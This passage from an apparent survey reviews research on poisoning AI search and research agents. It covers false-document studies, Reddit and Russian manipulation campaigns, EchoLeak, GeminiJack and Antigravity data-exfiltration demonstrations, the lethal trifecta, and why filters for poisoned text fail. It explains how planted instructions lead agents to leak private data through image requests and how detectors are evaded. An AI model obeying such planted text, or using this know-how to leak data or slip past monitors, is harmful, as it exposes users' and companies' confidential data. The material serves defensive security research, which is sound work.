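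The position of the false documents in the search results hardly mattered, but their timing did. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived at the start of its research, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before it wrote the report. An agent that keeps researching after reading a false document seems to have a chance to find something that contradicts it.

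Agents also took some account of where a claim came from. They accepted a false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document looked like a research paper, and in 46.2% when an obscure institution replaced the prestigious one. Documents that looked like social posts, the easiest kind of text for the public to publish, still persuaded them 37.5% of the time.

The researchers kept only documents that five language models, each with a search tool, had all identified as false. The agents in the experiment ran on three of those models. These models could recognise the falsehoods when checking was their only task, but often didn't during a long research job.

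Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research. They gave it the documents through its interface for a user's own sources, and it continued to search the web. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. This shows how Gemini treats false documents once it has them, but the researchers didn't test whether it would find them on the web. Users may also have good reason to expect an agent to trust files they supply.

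In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how much support a false claim appeared to have. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, consists of requests for product recommendations and 72,039 real web pages, to which the attacker adds 770 pages promoting invented brands. These pages come in three versions, with the same brand and claim in each. The first simply asserts the claim, the second places it in an ordinary-looking guide, ranking or review, and the third supports it with made-up ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback.

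The main measure is the fooled rate:

FR = (exposed runs that recommend the invented brand) / (exposed runs)

Since it leaves out runs in which the agent never saw the brand, it corresponds to Pr[M | E] above, except that the answer has to speak well of the brand and not just mention it. Bi and colleagues tested ten models on 120 questions. Four of the models, and the unweighted average over all ten, look like this:

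| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Claim with apparent support | Apparent support, with a warning in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| Average of all ten | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

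Fabricated support made agents easier to fool on average, though two of the ten did slightly better against it than against the bare claim. It affected the agents' reasoning more. A second model graded how well each agent recognised the evidence as unreliable, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 1.02 with bare claims to 0.33 with fabricated support. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap.

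The warning prompt told agents to be careful about false evidence. It raised the share of runs in which an agent looked for and opened an independent source about the brand from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for all three versions of the poison, but the fooled rate was still higher for the better-supported claims. Only 23 runs with the warning prompt accepted a false claim first and checked it afterwards, which is too few to tell whether checking works less well against fabricated support.

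Letting the model reason at length before acting helped more clearly, lowering the fooled rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models that the team tested with and without reasoning.

These are recent models, so the problem has persisted as models have improved. But the test is hard because an invented brand has no bad reviews, so the agent can only notice that good evidence is missing. The scoring is also strict, since calling a brand worth considering counts as a recommendation.

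### Changing a recommendation without an instruction

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested what happens when honest sources do contradict the attacker. They invented five products in each of 20 categories and wrote reviews that made one product clearly the best. The attacker wanted the agent to choose the third-best and could add three pages. Each category had 18 honest pages in the "dense" version and 6 in the "sparse" version. The agent searched in three rounds with three models. The experiments totaled 3,520 runs.

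The attacker used three kinds of pages. The first kind praised the target product. The second did the same but added a command telling AI assistants to recommend it, which makes these pages instruction poison. The third introduced an invented measure of quality on which the product did well, without including a command or calling the product the best overall.

| Attacker's pages | Target chosen, dense | Target chosen, sparse |
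| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0% | 0% |
| praise for the target | 0% | 6% |
| praise plus a command | 5% | 1% |
| an invented measure of quality | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in nearly all, but sided with the other sources. Adding a command made no statistically significant difference compared with no attack. The test used one simple command, so it doesn't show that instruction poison in general has stopped working.

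The invented measure worked better than the claim that the target is the best product, probably because no honest page disputed it. A reviewer can contradict that claim by ranking another product first, but can't dispute a measure they have never heard of. More than 96% of the reports mentioned the measure. The share that chose the actual best product fell from 100% to 80% in the dense version and 64% in the sparse one.

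In the sparse version, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the target in 47.5% of runs, Kimi K3 in 30.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report but rarely based its ranking on it.

Luo and colleagues then tried four defences, mostly with Qwen and DeepSeek, which together chose the target in 20.0% of runs without any defence. A detector for commands removed every page that contained one but none of the pages about the invented measure, so the rate stayed at 20.0%. Discarding searches that strayed from the user's question didn't change the rate either. Asking the agent to cross-check its sources cut it to 8.8%, but made the agent reluctant to recommend anything. Even with no attack, it picked the best product in only 86.2% of runs, down from 100%. The team's own defence marks pages that the agent found only by following up an idea from a single site. It lowered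 the rate to 15.0% without reducing accuracy, but barely helped against an attacker who had planned for it.

Praise for a product almost never worked in Luo and colleagues' experiment, while bare claims in HAE-GEO fooled agents 43% of the time. Luo and colleagues counted only first place as a success, and their target product had better-reviewed competitors, which helps explain the difference. Together, the two experiments suggest that agents are fairly good at weighing a claim against contrary evidence but much worse at noticing that a claim has no independent support.

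The exact percentages mean little for real products. One language model wrote all the honest pages, the search engine used plain keyword matching, and the team had switched off the models' reasoning, although reasoning made agents more robust in HAE-GEO. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 earlier studies of research agents and AI search and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product.

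### Manipulation on the live web

Researchers have since tried this on the live web by posting about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four English-language tools cited the concept within a week, according to Southern (2026), *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. This difference fits the lab results, since a search for a made-up concept can return only what its inventors wrote.

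In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Bi and colleagues recount that several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, although it had real competitors.

Companies have a commercial reason to do the same. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (June 2026), the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were spamming the forum to get their products into chatbots' answers. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. In a later 404 Media article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, one of them described a thread in which a supposedly ordinary user asked for health advice and afterwards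 added a link to an app. The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the replies.

These are the moderators' suspicions. They know their forums well but can't see who is behind an account. Neither article measures whether the posts changed any chatbot's answers.

In *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), the marketing company OtterlyAI reports that it built four subreddits and generated artificial activity in them as an experiment. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, is the practice of writing content so that AI search tools will use it. By the company's count, AI tools cited the four forums 474 times. Reddit then removed all four for content manipulation, along with 240 posts, and the cited pages disappeared. OtterlyAI sells services in this field, so it has an interest in showing that such content gets noticed, but less interest in admitting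 to a ban.

Reddit now uses AI to find marketing posts, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that the effort has cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Short comments that recommend a restaurant are harder to police, because real users post them too.

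Much of what people do to influence chatbots is open and honest. A candidate for Missouri's state legislature found that chatbots knew little about him, so he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots' answers improved, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). He used the same technical route as the attacks, but he wrote under his own name on his own site, and nobody suggests that what he wrote was false.

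Governments and their contractors have also shown interest in planting text on public pages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (March 2025) reported that Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, had published more than 3.6 million articles in the previous year. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in publicly editable Wikipedia articles in many languages, including Bashkir and Tatar.

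Leaked documents give more direct evidence of intent. Zaikova's summary of a *Bloomberg* report describes 73 internal files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company with links to the Kremlin. The files set out "Project 2026", a plan to build imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks to promote Russian narratives in search engines and language models. Armenia was one planned target. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) puts the number of sites in the thousands, though that figure comes from an AI-generated summary.

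Such campaigns have changed what chatbots tell people in individual cases. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a US Senate nominee in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each answered 128 questions on contested claims, and about 70% of the answers repeated contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that share its positions. The study chose these subjects because they lacked good sources, so the figure can't be generalized to ordinary questions.

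In the largest measurement, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. An answer that cites such a source doesn't necessarily repeat anything false. The share didn't rise before the election, though it probably would have if somebody had successfully planted material to sway the vote. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, which would mean that Russian speakers get these sources even when no campaign is under way.

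## How a low-trust document reaches an agent with high privileges

Most of the attacks so far changed what an agent wrote. An attacker who plants a document can also exploit the agent's access to private files, email or payment accounts, as with the contractor and the booking agent.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file where it should write debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The customer had no right to overwrite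 that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost the billing records.

Hardy found no fault in the code that wrote the notes, which became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file, the customer couldn't have supplied one for the billing records, because the customer had no permission to use them.

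An AI agent makes this problem harder. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that the user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that executes the action may all be separate. The Tymshare customer had to run the compiler, but according to *DelegateGuard* (2026), an attacker can now reach the deputy through the text that the user asked it to read.

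Some researchers define the term more narrowly. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), R is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, and an agent is a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee with no access to the salary database asks an agent to list everybody's salary, and the agent uses its own access to do so. An operator can prevent this by limiting the agent to the user's permissions, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. A planted document brings in a third person, its author:

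(author, target) ∉ R but (user, target) ∈ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

This user is entitled to see the data, so limiting the agent to the user's permissions doesn't stop the attack.

### Why every permission check passes

Suppose a hotel in Lisbon emails a company's finance director about its rates, and the email contains malicious instructions for AI agents about the payroll. Some days later, the director asks an AI assistant why staff costs have risen.

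| Step | What the system checks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hotel sends the email | whether outsiders may write to this address | yes |
| The retriever returns the email | whether the director may read it | yes |
| The agent opens the payroll file | whether the director may read it | yes |
| The email and the payroll enter one prompt | nothing | – |
| The agent displays or sends its output | whether the director may do this | yes |

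Each answer is correct, because companies want to receive email from strangers and directors need to read the payroll. But no step checks whether the hotel should be able to influence what happens to the payroll file.

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining two kinds of record whenever an agent calls a tool: who gave authority to whom, and where each piece of content came from. An inbox belongs in both, because the agent has permission to read it and it contains text from strangers. The company's mail server records who sent each email, but an ordinary permission check uses only the record of who gave authority to whom.

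False-fact poison, such as a false company rate in the hotel's email, would pass the same checks.

Splitting the work between several agents doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes systems in which an agent with few privileges retrieves documents and passes a summary of them to an agent that can act. The first agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, but its summary may lead the second agent to misuse its own access. The summary may also no longer show that the material came from outside.

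### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data by sending one email to an employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of it.

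*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the company and can't query Copilot, but can email an employee who sometimes uses it. Copilot can search that employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still required Copilot to retrieve the email in response to one of the employee's own questions. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot did so for questions on various topics.

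Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the data left through the answer it displayed. The employee's browser automatically requested an image from an outside address, and the request carried the data. According to Ravia, this could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, which required no action from customers, and disclosed it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot using outside communications in certain contexts. These options protect a company's data, but Copilot may then miss useful information from customers and suppliers.

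Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and had a small effect on integrity, but the database's analysts judged that it had neither effect.

Nobody appears to have used EchoLeak in a real attack. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, but the exfiltration they describe was a demonstration by researchers.

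### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia proposes a new term for what happened, "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this to an unprivileged program reaching protected resources through a more privileged one, which is very close to Hardy's confused deputy.

Ravia hopes a precise new term will help people protect against this threat. Programmers developed a specific protection against stack overflows, a kind of memory error, after distinguishing them from other buffer overflows. Aim also had a commercial reason to present the threat as new, because it sold guardrails based on these findings.

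Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", saw no need for another term. In a post with the same title as Ravia's, Willison (2025) argued that the underlying problem has always been that models can't take into account where each piece of text came from.

Willison seems right that the cause is old. The new term is still useful because it describes text from outside the company affecting the use of data from inside it, which a defence could check for without recognising the attacker's wording. But the term doesn't cover every harmful document. The one with the false hotel rate contains no instructions and doesn't require the model to look at anything private.

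### GeminiJack

Another security company, Noma Security, found a similar flaw in June 2025. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search systems. Noma published its findings in December under the name GeminiJack.

An attacker could plant text in Gemini Enterprise's data sources through an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The attack began when an employee's ordinary search returned that text. Noma's researchers explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* that companies choose in advance which data sources the system can search, and that those sources stay available for every query. So even if the employee had searched only for a hotel policy, the planted text could make the agent search the connected mail, calendars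 and documents for something else.

The data left in the same way as in EchoLeak, through an image request when the answer appeared on screen.

Google resolved the problem by November 2025, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and fully separated the two products. According to Noma's own post, the fix addressed the core confusion between instructions and content. But Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether Google solved the general problem or blocked one route of attack.

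The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed GeminiJack as a hazard, meaning a plausible risk of harm, because Google had fixed it before anybody reported harm (OECD, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data*, 2025). Both products were still exposed for months, since the full fix came about four months after the finders reported EchoLeak and about five months after the finders reported GeminiJack.

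### The lethal trifecta

Both attacks depended on who could write to the agent's corpus, what the agent could read, and what it could send. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) had already generalised from cases like these, warning against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make an agent with all three send out the private data.

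Willison's blog page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects further examples. The table compares three of the systems he has covered with the two above. Agentforce is a set of AI agents for sales and customer service, and Antigravity is a programming tool.

| System | Who could write | What the agent could read | How data could leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | anyone who could email an employee | the employee's mail, files and chats | an image request from the answer |
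| Gemini Enterprise (GeminiJack) | anyone who could email, invite or share a document with an employee | the sources that the company had connected | an image request from the answer |
| Salesforce Agentforce | anyone who filled in a company's web enquiry form | details of potential customers | an image request from the answer |
| GitHub's tool server for agents | anyone who could report a problem on a public project | private code | a proposed change to the code |
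| Google Antigravity | anyone with a web page | the user's code and cloud keys | the agent's web browser |

The first three systems leaked data through the way they displayed the answer, not through a messaging tool. An operator who checked only the list of tools could easily have concluded that the agent could not send data out.

An agent can also leak data through actions that look harmless. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a workplace agent that could email its own user without approval. Opening one of these emails could leak data to an attacker, even though the message went only to the user.

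Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web agent Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out. They can't do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, since one tool may supply the private data and another the channel for sending it out.

Willison also thinks detectors aren't enough, and calls a 95% catch rate a failing grade in security. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past a detector, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts got through would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

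The trifecta concerns data theft, so removing one part of it protects confidentiality much better than integrity. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make, but OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. An attack that causes a harmful action, such as a wrong booking, requires only that the agent reads untrusted text and can take that action. An operator can limit which sources the agent reads, or use information-flow control to limit what untrusted text can make it do.

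### Agents that search the web while holding credentials

A coding agent often looks up documentation on public websites while it has access to a company's source code and the keys to its cloud accounts. An operations agent may do the same while it manages servers. The author of a web page can reach either agent without contacting the company, as long as the agent finds the page.

In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this with Google's Antigravity. The agent read a web page disguised as a guide to connecting a piece of business software. Instructions on the page led it to collect code and cloud keys from the user's project and send them to an outside site. Antigravity's default limits on which files the agent could open and which sites it could visit didn't prevent the leak. Google had already listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that it was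 working to fix.

Willison recommends giving coding agents keys only for test accounts with strict spending limits. This reduces what an attacker can gain, though it doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

Newer coding agents may resist planted instructions much better. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode decides which actions to allow, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic tested human approval by showing 1,053 paid developers a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

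That test didn't involve planted text. To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in auto mode.

This is a strong result, but its strength depends on how much the attempts differed. After zero successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. This limit is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but 4% if repeated attempts at the same scenario add no information. A real attacker would also look for the scenario most likely to work. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could protect against a malicious third-party software package.

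### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm

EchoLeak, GeminiJack and the Antigravity attack were all demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four more such demonstrations from ten days in July 2026, with targets ranging from Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, to an agent's memory. Demonstrations show that an attack can work on a real product. To learn whether anyone is trying such attacks on strangers, researchers have searched the web for planted instructions.

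For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web. They found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

Only about 1% of these instructions resembled the attacks above. Thirteen were written to extract data, and 9 of those targeted the model's hidden instructions rather than a user's secrets. Another 157 were written to make the system run a damaging command. Many of the others were written to protect a site's content from reuse, expose bots, promote a product or make the model produce nonsense.

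In the web archive, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites, while comments and other user posts accounted for 2%. The scan therefore gives little evidence of strangers planting instructions on public forums, although the archive leaves out much of social media.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether 13 models would follow 100 different instructions when summarising the pages that contained them, with the pages supplied in four formats. Small open models followed the instructions in 4.2% of runs, and closed-source models in 0.6%. Pages converted to plain text had the highest rate, at 3.9% across all models, probably because conversion removes signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers. Many retrieval systems index plain text, so this may be the most relevant figure for them. The rates for other formats were lower partly because some long pages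 exceeded a model's context limit and produced no usable answer.

In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

These results cover simple, reused instructions that people had posted, tested on models that only summarised pages. They don't measure how often a careful attack on an agent with tools would succeed. The scan looked for known English phrases, so it would have missed unfamiliar wording, and it couldn't find documents poisoned with false facts. A site could also have shown its instructions only to AI agents.

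Google did a similar scan in 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. It found pranks, attempts at search promotion, messages telling AI agents to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners, and few used the advanced methods that researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the growth may be from a very low base.

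Press coverage could give a stronger impression of the threat than Google's own report does. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which draws on reports from Google and the security company Forcepoint, describes a web slowly filling up with traps. In its report, Google says attackers are experimenting, though it expects the attempts to become more common and more sophisticated.

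Other security companies have found attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported the first case it had observed of a page using planted instructions to get past an AI ad reviewer. Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

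Harm is harder to measure, because a scan of web pages can't show what an agent did after reading one. Victims may not notice the harm either. Reddy and Gujral explain that in EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link. The lack of confirmed victims in these reports is therefore only weak evidence that there were none. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, and he later predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026.

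## Why filters miss poisoned documents

Victims of a planted document may never notice it, so operators want software to catch it before an agent acts on it. Most detectors compute a score from some signal, such as a text's fluency, and flag anything beyond a threshold. A detector's recall is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

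### Perplexity

Some attacks adjust a planted text piece by piece until the retriever ranks it highly, which can leave strings that no person would write. A perplexity filter looks for such strings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL(T) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the text and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The filter removes texts above a cutoff.

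In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Clean Natural Questions documents scored 143. Poisoned documents tuned to the retriever Contriever scored 989, and those tuned to ANCE scored 5,726, so a perplexity filter would catch them easily. But documents tuned to a third retriever, Multilingual E5, scored 113, and documents from two attacks that produce readable text scored 119 and 74, all lower than the clean text.

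Zhang and colleagues found the same thing with their promotional forum text. They used three measures of fluency to compare 300 snippets containing it with 300 clean snippets of similar length. When they treated more fluent snippets as more suspicious, the AUROC was 0.615 to 0.675. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one, and 0.5 is chance. An ordinary perplexity filter treats less fluent text as more suspicious, so it does worse than chance here, at 0.325 to 0.385. Reversing the filter would give a weak detector that discards the most fluent genuine posts first.

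### Token masking

RAGMask, one of Pathmanathan and colleagues' own defences, looks for the part of a document that makes it match the question. It fetches more documents than the system needs, hides one short segment of each at a time, and recomputes the similarity score. If T∖m is the text T with segment m hidden, RAGMask deletes the segment when

S(Q, T) − S(Q, T∖m) ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold that the operator chooses. It then ranks the trimmed documents again and keeps the best. It never labels a document as poisoned, but a document that relied on a few inserted words should drop out of the results.

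The team tested four attacks on two datasets and four retrievers. RAGMask made all four attacks less successful, with only a small loss of relevant documents. A companion method, RAGPart, splits every document into fragments and averages their vectors. It stopped slightly more attacks but lost more relevant documents.

Masking requires many extra similarity calculations. For example, if the system fetches 20 documents of 500 tokens and hides 10 tokens at a time, it has to compute 1,000 extra vectors per question. This still takes less compute than running a large language model several times, because embedding models are small.

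In these experiments, the attacker took documents unrelated to the question and added something to get them retrieved. A document that answers the question falsely needs no such addition, because it is already on the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that names Berlin as the capital of France, and concede that no defence at the retrieval stage can recognise it as poison.

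### Retrieval scores

A text written to match one question may match it far better than any genuine document. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for this contrast in the scores of the retrieved passages, one using the gap between scores and another their spread. They set each threshold on 500 clean questions so that about 1% would raise a false alarm, and the system declined to answer whenever a detector flagged the results. They used the PoisonedRAG attack, with five retrieved passages and 100 questions per dataset. The table shows how many of the outputs containing the attacker's answer each detector stopped.

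| Planted passages per question | HotpotQA, gap | HotpotQA, spread | Natural Questions, gap | Natural Questions, spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Five | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

When the attacker planted five passages, the retriever returned only the attacker's passages for the HotpotQA questions, so none of them stood out. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. Even at a false-alarm rate of 20%, no detector stopped more than 4 of the 96 outputs. Detection failed in the same way with a different answering model and with two other ways of computing the scores.

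A third detector flagged sets of results whose lowest score was unusually low. With five planted passages, its AUROC was 0.000, meaning it ranked every poisoned set as less suspicious than every clean one. Flagging unusually high minimum scores instead would have separated them perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong didn't reverse the rule because that would have meant tuning the detector to an attack they had already seen. An operator who doesn't know how many passages an attacker will plant could flag both unusually low and unusually high minimum scores, but this would cause more false alarms.

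*GuardRAG* (2026) fetches extra documents, groups them by similarity and removes suspicious groups. It relies on the resemblance between planted texts that push the same false answer, a signal that gets stronger as more are planted. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted texts were closer to each other than to the genuine documents, and a clustering algorithm put all of them into a single group in 862 cases. This method could complement a detector that looks for one outlier, but a single planted document forms no group for it to remove.

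### Signals inside the model

Other detectors examine the language model while it reads the retrieved text. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for the last token of the prompt. They attack their own system to collect labelled examples of correct and poisoned answers, then train a small neural network to place examples of the same kind close together. Each new answer gets the label of its nearest example.

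RevPRAG has some of the best published results. On Natural Questions, it caught 98.2% to 99.4% of poisoned answers across five models, with false-alarm rates of 0.6% to 1.9%. To use it, an operator needs examples of attacks to train on and access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack. The false-alarm rates cover only correct answers, so they don't measure how often RevPRAG would mistake an ordinary error for an attack. The models were also old and small by 2026 standards, with at most 13 billion parameters.

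In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned answers often have lower perplexity than clean ones, so the model appears more confident when it is wrong. Detectors that look for low-confidence answers therefore miss them. The researchers propose checking attention instead, which is the weight the model gives each document. Attention concentrates on the poisoned documents in attacked runs and is more spread out in ordinary runs. But it would probably also concentrate on an honest document if no other document contained the answer, as with a company's travel policy.

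A method called TRACE measures which words in the retrieved passages most affect the start of the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in several passages. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* that recall was above 90% for nearly all of six models and false-alarm rates were below 10%, but at different settings. At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88.1% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 13.2%.

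Genuine documents also repeat the right answer. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of search results in which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of its runs on them. They acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish passages that agree because they are true from passages that agree because one attacker wrote them all.

### Detectors for commands

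Instruction poison gives a detector something more definite to find. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, compared ten systems on 263 direct commands, 250 commands hidden in the output of tools, and 339 harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks. Karunanidhi develops one of the systems, Aegis, an open-source memory store for agents. It screens each new memory in four stages, which check the format, look for secrets such as passwords, apply fixed rules for commands, and ask a language model. These are six of the ten:

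| Screen | Direct commands caught | Hidden commands caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple word patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all stages, with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

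The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% recall with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but the table gives 3.5% for that version. Haiku on its own caught more commands at the same false-alarm rate. The check for secrets flagged every hidden command that the first three stages caught, because the text contained strings that looked like passwords or keys, and the rules for commands flagged none of them.

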